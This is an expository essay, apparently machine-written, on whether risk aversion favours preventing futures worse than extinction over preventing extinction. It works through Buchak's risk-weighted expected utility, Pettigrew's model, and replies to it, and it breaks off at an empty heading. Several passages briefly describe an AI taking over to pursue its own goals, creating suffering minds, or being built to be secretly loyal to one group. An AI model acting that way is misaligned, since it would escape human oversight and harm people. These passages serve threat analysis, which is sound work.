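# Risk aversion as a reason to prioritize preventing the worst futures over preventing extinction

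## Extinction, worse futures and aversion to risk

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of many choices people make now. Its defenders argue that if the number of future people is very large, even a small change to humanity's long-run prospects could outweigh a great deal of good done today. Many longtermists conclude that the best way to help the far future is to lower the probability that humanity dies out early. Others would put more effort into preventing long-lasting futures that are worse than extinction, such as a civilisation full of suffering or a permanent tyranny. Attitude to risk is one source of this disagreement, since a person who gives extra weight to bad outcomes may have reason to prioritize preventing the worst futures. Should a risk-averse person who cares about the far future give one more dollar or working year to preventing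 extinction, or to preventing futures worse than extinction?

The case for reducing extinction risk rests largely on expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10²⁴, given some chance of space settlement and of conscious digital minds. They also run their calculations on a far more cautious figure of 10¹⁴. Extinction is permanent, and they expect survival to last a very long time too, so shifting probability from one to the other has lasting effects. Cutting the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives on the cautious figure and ten quadrillion on the main one. The argument also assumes that future lives will, on average, be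 well worth living.

### Futures worse than extinction

Whether a future is worse than extinction depends on how we measure value. Writers on the subject mostly use total welfare, which counts happiness as positive, suffering as negative, and a world with nobody in it as zero. By this measure, a long future is worse than extinction if its suffering outweighs its happiness. They focus on two kinds of catastrophe that could lead to such a future.

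An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a wiki entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, sets the threshold at suffering that vastly exceeds everything Earth has seen so far. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses a relative threshold, under which the suffering must be significant compared with the future suffering that people can expect and influence. The choice matters because a civilisation spread over many star systems could cross the first threshold while nearly all its members flourished.

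DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts s-risks by cause into incidental, agential and natural. Incidental s-risks are side effects of large projects. Althaus and Gloor's main example is a powerful AI system that does not care about suffering and creates suffering minds, as workers or inside simulations, because they are useful to it. Agential s-risks come from deliberate harm by beings who control many resources, and natural s-risks come from processes that involve no agent.

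S-risks and existential catastrophes only partly overlap. Nick Bostrom introduced the term existential risk for outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent hell would be both an existential catastrophe and an s-risk. An asteroid that kills everyone would be an existential catastrophe without astronomical suffering. Althaus and Gloor describe the opposite case, a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. They count this as an s-risk because of the enormous amount of suffering, yet only about one being in ten billion is unhappy and civilisation keeps almost all of its potential. ignoranceprior and colleagues class s-risks as a kind of existential risk, which is right for the hellish cases but too broad for this one. Human extinction and an s-risk can also occur together,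 if an AI system wipes out humanity and then fills space with suffering minds.

In the same example, the future with 10³⁵ happy individuals is vastly better than extinction in terms of total welfare, even though it contains an s-risk. A risk-averse person who wants to avoid futures worse than extinction is therefore trying to prevent only some s-risks.

Stable totalitarianism is a worldwide tyranny that can keep itself in power indefinitely. The economist Bryan Caplan brought the idea into the study of global catastrophes, and in a post on Econlib (2008) he describes the threat as a world totalitarian government that lasts a thousand years or more. Past regimes have been far shorter. Nazi Germany lasted twelve years, and the Kim dynasty in North Korea, one of the long-lived cases, has lasted more than 75. In an earlier post on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether these regimes were inherently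 short-lived or whether their short lives were a lucky accident. He thinks succession explains much of the pattern. A totalitarian state with freer rivals must expose its future leaders to outside influences or fall behind, and those influences weaken the leaders' commitment. A world government would have no rivals, so it would not face this pressure.

Technology could remove other obstacles. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes three steps: a totalitarian regime has to emerge, come to dominate all or much of the world, and then entrench itself. War, internal resistance and failed successions have stopped every regime so far. Advanced AI might help a dictator win wars through military superiority, suppress resistance through surveillance, and avoid a failed succession by handing power to an AI that does not die and need not change its goals.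 Greaves and MacAskill describe a similar danger they call entrenchment, where an authoritarian leader uses superintelligent AI to take over the world and then hands power to it. They also discuss AI takeover, where the AI pursues its own goals. In either case, they note, the resulting civilisation might be large and long-lived, so its quality matters as much as its existence.

80,000 Hours judges that stable totalitarianism could be as bad as extinction or worse. Judged by total welfare, a regime that denied everyone freedom but left most lives worth living would still be better than extinction, even though it would waste most of what humanity could achieve. A regime that kept most people in torment would be far worse than extinction.

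### Two accounts of risk aversion

Someone is risk-averse, in the broadest sense, if they prefer a safe prospect to one with the same average but more spread-out outcomes. Ranking prospects by expected value rules out this preference, because it makes a sure 50 units of welfare and an even chance of 100 or nothing equally good. Decision theorists have two main ways to allow for risk aversion.

The older account still averages value over probabilities, but it makes value a concave function of total welfare, so each extra unit of welfare adds less value than the one before. One simple function of this kind counts every unit below zero twice. An even chance of a world at +10 and a world at −10 then has an average value of half of 10 minus half of 20, or −5, which is worse than a certain world at zero. The aversion to risk comes entirely from how bad the bad outcome is. On this account, anyone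 for whom value rises in a straight line with welfare must be indifferent to risk.

The newer account leaves the value of outcomes alone and changes the weights. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, holds that rational choice has three components, namely utilities (how good each outcome is), probabilities and attitudes to risk. Her rule is risk-weighted expected utility, or REU. To apply it, list the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Then:

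REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The formula starts with the worst outcome, which is guaranteed as a minimum, and adds each successive improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. The risk function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is less than p between 0 and 1, as with r(p) = p^k for any k above 1, improvements count for less and bad outcomes count for more. A larger k means stronger risk aversion.

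Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates the rule with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who cares only about pleasure and gets the same amount from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks the two equally likely. The gamble has an expected utility of 50, so by the orthodox rule she should take it. Under REU the safe reserve is worth 49 whatever her risk function, because its outcome is certain, and the gamble is worth 0 + r(½) × 100. She therefore prefers the safe reserve whenever r(½) is below 0.49. With r(p) = p^k, that happens once k exceeds about 1.03, which is a very slight aversion to risk.

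Larger values of k have more noticeable effects. The table gives the number of guaranteed sightings that Sheila would value as much as each gamble.

| Gamble | k = 1 (neutral) | k = 1.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 100 species | 80 | 71.6 | 64 |
| 50% chance of 100 species | 50 | 35.4 | 25 |
| 10% chance of 100 species | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |

Pettigrew considers an aversion just above k = 1.5 moderate. The long shot loses the largest share of its value, two thirds at k = 1.5, while the 80% chance loses about a tenth.

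A defender of the orthodox rule can object that Sheila's choice proves nothing about weights. If she prefers 49 sightings for certain, perhaps she does not value 100 sightings more than twice as much as 49, whatever Pettigrew stipulates. Her case alone does not settle the matter. The Allais paradox, described in Mogensen's *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2022), is harder to explain in this way. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money makes both preferences fit expected utility, because the second choice is the first with the same 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. REU can fit them. With r(p) = p³ and utility proportional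 to money, the certain $1 million is worth 1 and the gamble 0.974, while the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.005 and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.0013. Some theorists reply that people in such cases also care about regret, and that describing the outcomes more fully rescues the orthodox rule. The dispute is still open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility.

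REU appeals to longtermists because they can adopt it without changing their view of what is good. Pettigrew points out that consequentialism, the view that the best acts are those with the best results, ranks outcomes but leaves open how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. A person can therefore hold that value is total welfare and still choose by REU. The older account requires changing the scale on which outcomes are ranked, so that a happy life adds less value to a world that already has many.

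The difference between the accounts matters in some choices, although Greaves and MacAskill treat it as unimportant for their purposes. Suppose that value is the square root of welfare, and that the stakes are the same as in Sheila's choice. If nothing else exists, the sure 49 is better, with a value of 7 against the gamble's expected value of 5. If we add 10,000 units of welfare that will exist whatever she does, the gamble is better, because the square-root curve is almost straight at that level. Under REU, the extra 10,000 units raise the value of both options equally, so their ranking doesn't change.

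### Aversion to making no difference

Many donors who describe themselves as averse to risk mean that they fear their own money will achieve nothing. Rethink Priorities' guide *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* classifies this fear as difference-making risk aversion, separate from the wish to avoid the worst states of the world and from ambiguity aversion, which is caution about unknown probabilities.

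*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor, Evie, with $1,000 to give. If she spends it on preventing extinction, her gift may have a one in a trillion trillion chance of making the difference. If she spends it on global health, she will probably do a modest amount of good. Aversion to making no difference gives her a reason to choose global health. Aversion to risk in how the world turns out gives her no such reason, because humanity faces its risks whether or not she is the one who reduces them.

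Greaves and colleagues also argue that the wish to make a difference can conflict with benevolence. Suppose a coin toss will leave the world with 10 units of value on heads and 0 on tails if a donor does nothing. Option A adds 10 either way, so the world ends at 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, so the world ends at 10 or 21. A donor sufficiently averse to making no difference picks A, because its contribution is certain. But for the world, A is an even chance of 10 or 20 and B is an even chance of 10 or 21, so B is plainly better. The donor's motive concerns their own contribution, whereas the choice between preventing extinction and preventing worse futures depends on aversion to risk in the value of the world as a whole.

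### Where extinction ranks

In risk-weighted expected utility (REU) with the risk-averse function r(p) = p², an outcome with a 1% probability gets a weight of 1.99% if it is the worst possible, about twice its probability, and 0.01% if it is the best, a hundredth of its probability. Other things equal, risk aversion therefore favours lowering the chance of the worst outcome.

Greaves and MacAskill write that risk aversion seems to strengthen the case for longtermism, since the projects they discuss reduce the risk of catastrophe. A year later, Greaves and colleagues were more cautious, and accepted that risk aversion can either strengthen or weaken the case. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, preventing it only shifts probability to better outcomes, so a risk-averse person has even more reason to prevent it. If some possible futures are worse than extinction, preventing it shifts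 some probability to better outcomes and some to worse ones, and risk aversion gives more weight to the shift to worse ones. Pettigrew builds a model in which a billion years of misery ranks below extinction.

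## The argument that aversion to risk counts against preventing extinction

Most longtermists expect the future to be good on balance. Pettigrew grants this, along with total welfare as the measure of a good outcome, and changes only the rule for choosing under uncertainty, from expected value to REU. Under REU, a moderately risk-averse person should regard a reduction in extinction risk as a change for the worse, and should prefer hastening extinction to doing nothing.

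Pettigrew does not recommend acting on this conclusion. The argument appeared in 2022 as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, and in 2024 in *The Monist*. In the abstract of the 2024 version, Pettigrew expects many readers to treat the conclusion as a refutation of the longtermist's account of value or of consequentialism, but he remains agnostic. He means the argument as a challenge to longtermists who find the conclusion absurd to identify the step that fails.

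### Four possible futures

In the model, a donor with a large sum of money can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that lowers the risk of extinction and tries to improve future lives, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity. Both charities are imaginary. The future can go in four ways, and the table shows how likely each one is if the donor does nothing. One unit of utility is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness.

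| Future | What happens | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10 billion people at a time, for a billion years, nearly all living wonderful lives | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Middling | A long mediocre future, or a shorter and happier one | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 |
| Early extinction | Humanity dies out within a century, after mediocre lives | 10⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Long miserable | 10 billion people at a time, for a billion years, nearly all in unremitting suffering | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |

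The utility of the long happy future is the number of people alive at any one time multiplied by the number of years. The long mediocre future has the same utility as ten years of such happiness for 10 billion people, or a much longer period of barely good lives. Early extinction has the utility of a hundred years at the long mediocre future's average rate. For the long miserable future, Pettigrew assumes that pain can be as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, and he imagines that a small oligarchy might have enslaved everyone else.

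He chose probabilities favorable to longtermists. Average well-being has risen greatly over the past thousand years, and longtermists expect the trend to continue, so he makes the long happy future a hundred times more likely than the long miserable one. His 1% chance of extinction within a century is deliberately conservative.

### Why survival makes both extremes likelier

Humanity can only have a billion wonderful years, or a billion terrible ones, if it survives, so anything that makes survival more likely tends to raise the chance of both. In the model, a donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁵, and the other three futures gain that probability in proportion to how likely they already were. Almost all of it goes to the middling future. The long happy future gains about 10⁻¹⁰ and the long miserable one about 10⁻¹².

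A defender of the fund might say that it aims at a happy future as well as a long one. An earlier paper, Pettigrew's *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), anticipates this reply and points out that the fund might make the future long but fail to make it happy. Some protective work may even create new dangers. Virologists sometimes engineer more dangerous versions of a virus to prepare vaccines and treatments, and a malicious group that obtained such a virus could hold whole societies to ransom. Pettigrew thinks that research on AI safety and nuclear safety carries a similar risk, because people who imagine the worst uses of a technology to prevent them may also write a blueprint for those uses.

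In that paper he assumed that the fund adds one unit of probability to the miserable future for every three it adds to the happy one. The later model assumes one for every hundred. This makes it the stronger argument, since it reaches the same conclusion from an assumption much more favorable to the longtermist.

### The arithmetic

The long happy future contributes 10⁻⁵ × 10¹⁹ = 10¹⁴ to the expected value of the prospect, and the long miserable one contributes −10¹², which is a hundred times smaller in magnitude. A donation to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units of expected utility. Pettigrew notes that if the same money could instead save a hundred young children from a fatal illness, it would add about seven thousand years of life, at a lower level of happiness.

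Now suppose the donor chooses by REU with r(p) = p^1.5. The best outcome gets a weight of r(10⁻⁵) = 10⁻⁷·⁵, or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁸. The worst outcome gets 1 − r(1 − 10⁻⁷), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying by the utilities gives about +3.2 × 10¹¹ for the long happy future and −1.5 × 10¹² for the long miserable one, so the miserable future now outweighs the happy one by almost five to one.

The next table shows how much each future contributes to the value of the prospect, and how much that contribution changes when the risk of extinction falls by 10⁻⁵.

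| Future | Contribution, expected value | Contribution, k = 1.5 | Change, expected value | Change, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | +10¹⁴ | +3.2 × 10¹¹ | +1,010 million | +4.8 million |
| Middling | +9.9 × 10¹⁰ | +9.9 × 10¹⁰ | +1 million | +1.5 million |
| Early extinction | +100 | +150 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Long miserable | −10¹² | −1.5 × 10¹² | −10 million | −15.2 million |
| Total | +9.9 × 10¹³ | −1.1 × 10¹² | +1,001 million | −8.9 million |

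For the risk-averse donor, giving to the Happy Future Fund is therefore worse than doing nothing. The Quiet End Foundation shifts the same amount of probability in the opposite direction, so giving to it is better than doing nothing by about the same margin.

Risk aversion of this kind produces this result mostly by discounting a small chance of an enormous good. It reduces the weight on the best future to about a three-hundredth of its probability, while it raises the weight on the worst future to only one and a half times its probability, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

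The model also yields a simple test for any k. Lowering the risk of extinction makes the prospect worse when

10¹² > 10^(19 − 5k) + 0.99^k × 10¹¹

The left side is the probability of the long miserable future multiplied by its badness. The right side is the value of the long happy future, reduced by the risk function, plus the value of the middling future, which the risk function barely changes. At k = 1 the right side is about a hundred times larger. The two sides are equal at a k of about 1.41, and above that, survival counts as a change for the worse. A person with k = 1.41 would give up an even chance of 100 new birds for about 38 certain ones, which is not an extreme attitude. With the numbers in Pettigrew's earlier paper, the two sides are equal at a lower k, about 1.08.

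### How the result depends on the numbers

Pettigrew tests the result by changing his inputs. He had set the probability of extinction at 1%, but the philosopher Toby Ord puts it at one in six, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus put it at one in fifty in August 2022. For any k of 1.5 or more, the Quiet End Foundation beats the Happy Future Fund whatever the probability of extinction. A higher risk of extinction makes every other future less likely but does not change the relative probabilities of the happy and miserable futures, on which the result mainly depends. Varying the donor's effect on extinction risk from one in ten million to one in a hundred does not change the result either.

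Other tests change what counts as good. If animals and digital minds matter too, the long happy future may contain more happiness and the long miserable one more suffering. Multiplying every utility by the same factor does not change any REU comparison, but adding beings only to the long futures widens the gap in favour of extinction. He also points out that the well-being of livestock has fallen sharply while their numbers have risen, so the upward trend in human welfare may not extend to other minds.

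Great art, science and philosophy may have value beyond the pleasure they give. If so, the long happy future is better than its total happiness suggests, but the miserable future is no worse for lacking them. At k = 1.5 the verdict holds as long as such goods multiply the value of the happy future by no more than about 2.5. At k = 1.6 it holds even if they multiply it by 8. This limit rises quickly because each increase of 0.1 in k divides the weight on a one-in-100,000 outcome by about three.

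One might instead hold that human existence is good in itself, however people live. This would raise the value of the miserable future too, and could reverse the verdict. Pettigrew rejects this view because he thinks human existence matters for what people can do with it, such as loving one another or making art, and the people in the long miserable future never get to do these things. He gives a similar answer to those who appeal to people's wish that humanity continue. He argues that people want, and past generations worked for, a future that goes well on balance, and a billion years of misery would thwart that wish.

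The verdict is least secure when the donation also improves the quality of the future. To model this, Pettigrew multiplies the probability of the long happy future by 2n and that of the middling future by n, leaves that of the long miserable future unchanged, and rescales the three to sum to the probability of survival. Because the middling future already has nearly all the probability, this in effect doubles the chance of the happy future and divides the chance of the miserable one by roughly n. If n is 5, the donation removes about four fifths of the risk of a long miserable future. He gives both charities the same benefit, reasoning that the Quiet End Foundation could spend part of its money this way too.

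| Risk aversion | When the Happy Future Fund overtakes the Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|
| k = 1.5 | Almost at once, as n rises above 1 |
| k = 1.7 | When n is nearly 5 |
| k = 2 | Not yet at n = 9 |

He concludes that a person with k = 2 would need a very dramatic shift towards quality before preferring the Happy Future Fund. He is right if the choice is between two charities that both improve the future, but that comparison is little help in deciding whether the Happy Future Fund is better than doing nothing. At k = 1.5, preventing extinction leaves the donor 8.9 million units worse off. Cutting the risk of the long miserable future by about six parts in a million would make up for this, so even a little success in improving the future is enough to beat the status quo. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, go further and suggest working directly on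 the threats that could make a long future miserable.

Pettigrew's checks do not raise the probabilities of both extreme futures at the same time. Suppose the long happy future has a probability of one in 1,000 and the long miserable one a probability of one in 100,000. The happy future is still a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but preventing extinction now ranks higher at k = 1.5, because the risk function discounts a one-in-1,000 chance much less severely than a one-in-100,000 chance. With probabilities of 10% and 0.1%, preventing extinction ranks higher until k reaches about 3. A longtermist who thinks humanity has a decent chance of a wonderful future can therefore accept Pettigrew's rule, and a fair amount of risk aversion, without accepting his conclusion.

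The value of the middling future matters just as much, and he does not vary it by itself. His figure of 10¹¹ is very low for a future that might last a billion years. Spread over 10¹⁹ years of life, it makes the average year barely better than nothing. In the earlier paper he valued the same kind of future at 10¹³. With that figure in the later model, preventing extinction comes out ahead at k = 1.5 and at k = 2. It comes out behind only if the long miserable future has a probability above about one in a million, ten times what he assumes.

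The conclusion also reverses if the probability of the long miserable future falls from ten in a hundred million to about four in a hundred million at k = 1.5, or to about one in a hundred million at k = 2. In an online discussion of the paper, Pettigrew agreed that the result is reasonably sensitive to this probability, which is among the hardest numbers in the model to estimate.

### Whether the verdict discredits the rule

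Apart from the numbers, the argument needs three premises:

1. The morally right choice is the one that the correct decision theory picks out, given some attitudes that belong to the person choosing and some that morality fixes.
2. The correct decision theory is REU.
3. A person who applies REU to moral questions should use their own probabilities and their own attitude to risk, as long as these are reasonable, but should take utilities from the correct account of what is good.

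Pettigrew also gives a stronger version of the argument, in which the decision-maker uses the risk attitudes of the people the choice affects and gives extra weight to those who are risk-averse. Its conclusion applies to everyone, including donors who are not risk-averse themselves.

One response is to accept the conclusion, and Pettigrew has no reply to people who do. He points out that longtermists already ask donors to give up a near-certain chance of saving lives for a tiny chance of a vast benefit, so they can't easily dismiss an argument because its conclusion is counterintuitive.

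Most critics would rather give up REU, and one reason for doing so has nothing to do with extinction. Sheila, the birdwatcher, prefers seeing 49 species for certain to an even chance of seeing 100 or none. On Monday she chooses between these options for a trip on Wednesday, where the gamble succeeds only if the migration has not started. On Tuesday she faces the same choice for Thursday, except that the gamble succeeds only if the migration has started. If she gambles both times, she is certain to see 100 species, because exactly one gamble must succeed. If she plays safe both times, she sees only 98, so her caution seems to lose her two species with no benefit in return.

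Pettigrew's reply depends on whether Sheila knows on Monday that a second choice is coming. If she doesn't, he sees nothing troubling in the result. Maximizing expected utility can also lead a person into a pair of bets that loses money for certain, if new evidence changes their beliefs between the bets. If she does know, she can work out that after gambling on Monday she will want to gamble on Tuesday as well, so her real choice on Monday is between 98 and 100 guaranteed sightings, and she takes the 100. The reply works for Sheila because her gambles offset each other. A donor deciding about extinction has no second gamble that turns out well whenever humanity's future goes badly, so risk aversion still affects that choice.

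The extinction verdict is itself another reason to doubt REU. When Pettigrew posted a version of the paper online, one reader objected that the main point of REU is to capture the choices of ordinary risk-averse people, and that it fails to do so here. Such people would think it insane to ask whether humanity should destroy the world to avoid a one-in-ten-million risk of a dystopia when the future is vastly more likely to be wonderful. If REU implies that they should say yes, it describes their attitude to risk poorly.

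Pettigrew conceded that the reader was probably right about how people would react, but he thought that expected utility fares no better. Most people would also refuse to let a million people die now to raise the probability of humanity's billion-year survival by one in 10¹⁴, even though that increase is worth ten billion lives on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future beings. He added that ordinary people may recoil because they do not measure value by total happiness, in which case their reaction is little evidence about REU.

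The reader was not satisfied, and objected that the argument needs only the claim that the worst dystopia is as bad as the best utopia is good, not total happiness as the measure of value. Many people who accept that claim would still refuse to end the world. The reader also thought that a counterintuitive result counts more against REU than against expected utility, which has other arguments in its favor. Pettigrew had said elsewhere in the discussion that Buchak offers a further argument for REU, though it is complicated and might not have the same force as the intuitions about risk.

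The reader's question does not quite match Pettigrew's model, however. It describes a future that is very likely to be wonderful, whereas Pettigrew gives a wonderful future one chance in 100,000 and assigns nearly all the remaining probability to a future barely better than nothing. If the wonderful future had a probability of 90% and the dystopia one in ten million, REU with k = 1.5 or k = 2 would strongly favour survival, as ordinary people do. The objection would be stronger if people also rejected Pettigrew's conclusion after hearing his probabilities and utilities.

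## The case for working on the worst futures directly

Someone can accept every step of Pettigrew's argument and still have no reason to want humanity to end. The risk-averse donor in his model counts survival as a change for the worse only because it might lead to a billion years of misery. A donor who fears that future can try to make it less likely while humanity lives on. The argument for putting effort there runs as follows:

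1. When the outcome is uncertain, bad outcomes deserve more weight, and good ones less, than their probabilities alone would give them.
2. Some of the futures open to a surviving humanity are worse than extinction.
3. Some kinds of work make those futures less likely.
4. Therefore, a risk-averse person who cares about the far future should move effort from preventing extinction to work of that kind.

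The premises give a reason to value work on the worst futures, but they do not quite show that someone with a limited budget should prioritize it. For that, the work must do more good than the same effort spent on preventing extinction. Risk aversion partly supports that comparison, because it changes how much each bit of probability counts, but the comparison also depends on how much each kind of work can achieve.

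### Support for the premises

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends giving extra weight to bad outcomes. She argues that people choosing under uncertainty have two aims: prudence, which means making sure the worse outcomes are not too bad or too likely, and venturesomeness, which means making sure the better outcomes are very good. Reason does not require any particular trade-off between these aims, so a wide range of attitudes is reasonable.

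Her example is a choice between two climate policies. If governments do not limit emissions, future people face a 5% chance of drastic warming, worth −10,000 to them, and a 95% chance of a good outcome worth 500. Limits reduce the chance of drastic warming to 1% but also reduce the value of the good outcome to 0. By expected value, the policy without limits is better, at −25 against −100. With the risk function r(p) = p^2.5, the policy with limits is better, at about −250 against −760. A person this risk-averse would therefore give up a large and very probable benefit to make a disaster less likely, which is the kind of trade that the argument about the far future supports.

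Buchak also explains why attitudes to risk should matter more here than in everyday choices. Two people might disagree about whether to take a certain four dollars or a single coin flip for ten. If they faced that choice many times, they would almost certainly both choose the flips, because the average would settle close to five dollars. Risk attitudes make the most difference when the choice comes only once and the bad outcome is far worse than the others, and both are true of humanity's long-run future.

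The second premise requires such futures to have a non-negligible probability. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes one way a tyranny might become permanent. If rulers can replace human workers with AI systems, strikes and civil disobedience lose their force. The rulers could also replace their own supporters, on whom every past regime has depended. This helps explain how a regime could last, but it does not show that life under the regime would be worse than no life at all, which the premise also requires.

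The third premise has the least evidence behind it, though several groups do relevant work. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) studies how to reduce conflict and promote cooperation between powerful AI systems, and its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) gives reducing s-risks as the purpose of that research. Others work on preventing tyranny. *How to make the future better* puts first, among priorities other than AI takeover and engineered pandemics, preventing autocracy after human-level AI arrives. Forethought is concerned with AI systems built to be secretly loyal to one person or group, since an entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems.

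However, only a few dozen people at a handful of organisations work on the risk that AI will concentrate power, and fewer still do so full time, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Nobody knows how tractable the problem is, because so few people have tried anything. 80,000 Hours still sees two grounds for optimism. Almost everyone has an interest in preventing such a concentration of power, including most people who are powerful now and might lose out to a rival, and some technical safeguards against training AI to serve one person's interests look promising. But no one has yet measured a reduction in the risk.

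### Moving probability out of the worst future

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh set out the possible futures in a small table, which can be drawn like this:

| If humanity survives | If humanity dies out early |
|---|---|
| Long happy | |
| Middling | Extinction |
| Long miserable | |

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe the long miserable future with a phrase from Winston Churchill, who wrote in 1931 of a world so wretched that a collision with a wandering star "might be a merciful deliverance". Pettigrew's risk-averse donor moves probability from all the futures in which humanity survives to extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh propose moving it from the long miserable future to the middling and happy ones instead. Their examples of problems to work on include permanent totalitarianism, factory farming, war and poverty.

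They claim that, whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift probability from a long miserable future to the middling and happy futures than to shift the same amount to extinction. They give no proof, but there is a short one that uses stochastic dominance. As Easwaran (2026) defines it in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, one gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every level of utility, it offers at least as high a chance of doing at least that well.

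Suppose some work reduces the probability of the long miserable future by a small amount d. The table shows how this changes the chance of reaching each level, depending on which outcomes become more likely instead.

| Chance of a future at least as good as | If d goes to extinction | If d goes to the middling future | If d goes to the long happy future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early extinction | +d | +d | +d |
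| The middling future | no change | +d | +d |
| The long happy future | no change | no change | +d |

Every entry in the middling column is at least as high as the matching entry in the extinction column, and one is higher. The same is true of the long happy column compared with either of the others. Each move further up the scale of futures therefore dominates the moves below it.

REU respects this ordering because it multiplies each step up in utility by r of the chance of doing at least that well. Let P be the chance of a middling or happy future before the change. Sending d to the middling future then beats sending it to extinction by

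[r(P + d) − r(P)] × (utility of the middling future − utility of extinction)

Both factors are positive as long as r is strictly increasing, so the result holds for risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking people. It also holds if value is a concave function of welfare, because such a function changes the distances between the futures but not their order. Easwaran cites Christian Tarsney's argument that respecting stochastic dominance might be the only property all reasonable decision theories share. To reject the result, someone would have to deny that the middling future is better than extinction.

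With Pettigrew's numbers, though, the gap is tiny. If d is one in a billion, moving that probability from the long miserable future to extinction adds about 10¹⁰ units of expected value, and moving it to the middling future instead adds only another 100. The dominance argument leaves out a larger advantage of direct work, which is that it can target the miserable future, whereas extinction removes the good futures as well.

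Suppose a donor wants to reduce the probability of the long miserable future by 1%. In Pettigrew's model, they could do this by raising the chance of extinction from 1% to about 2%, which would also reduce the chance of the happy future by 1%. At k = 1.5, the extinction route is worth about 9 billion units. Reducing the chance of the miserable future directly is worth 15 billion and doesn't involve killing anyone. A risk-neutral donor would count the extinction route as a loss of about a trillion units.

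Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that work against tyranny, war or factory farming seems more feasible than a plan to end humanity, and that it may also benefit people alive now, so it is worth doing on a wider range of moral views.

### Why hastening extinction could make misery more likely

A defender of extinction might reply that a tyranny people prevent this century could arise in the next, whereas extinction would prevent every later danger. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer that a real attempt to hasten extinction would probably make a long, miserable future more likely.

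They doubt that humanity would ever die out by choice, given how many people want children. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, accepts that it will fail because it would need every person to comply. Any realistic attempt would therefore be violent or coercive, so Pettigrew's Quiet End Foundation has no real counterpart. Such an attempt might also fail, and the survivors would then live in a poorer and more dangerous world, with less of the international cooperation needed to improve it.

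In his model, a very small side effect of this kind would undo the case for causing extinction. At k = 1.5, raising the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 is worth about 8.9 million units. That gain disappears if the attempt also raises the probability of the long miserable future by about 6 × 10⁻¹³, roughly one 17-millionth of the added chance of extinction. Nobody could be confident that a violent attempt would add less than that.

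Kowalczyk and Venkatesh do not claim to refute Pettigrew's ranking. They allow that extinction sooner might be better than extinction later if those were the options, but deny that anyone faces this choice.

They also find a strange consequence of REU for people who want to buy time. In their example, two planets will share the same fate. Both civilisations have a 30% chance of becoming dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance of becoming utopias, worth 100 each, while an empty planet is worth 0. With r(p) = p², the gamble on one planet is worth −2, so a risk-averse humanity would rather end its own civilisation than take it. Humanity can do so now, or wait to see whether a new technology, which has an even chance of working, will let it prevent civilisation from arising on the other planet too.

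If humanity does not wait, the gamble on the other planet remains and is worth −2. If humanity waits, the other planet has a 15% chance of dystopia, a 50% chance of being empty and a 35% chance of utopia, and this prospect is worth −15.5. Waiting therefore ranks lower, even though it has a 50% chance of removing a gamble that is worse than nothing. This happens because REU weights outcomes by rank. Halving the chance of utopia cuts its weight to a quarter, from 0.49 to 0.1225, while halving the chance of dystopia cuts its weight only from 0.51 to about 0.28.

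This problem arises only because the technology removes the utopia along with the dystopia. It therefore doesn't necessarily threaten direct work on the worst futures, much of which is research that would give later generations the means to prevent them. Suppose the technology could instead replace a dystopia with an empty planet and leave a utopia alone. Waiting would then give a 15% chance of dystopia, a 15% chance of an empty planet and a 70% chance of utopia, which is worth 21.25. If waiting has no downside, an ability to prevent only the bad outcome is always worth waiting for, because having it dominates not having it.

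### Equal cuts in the two risks

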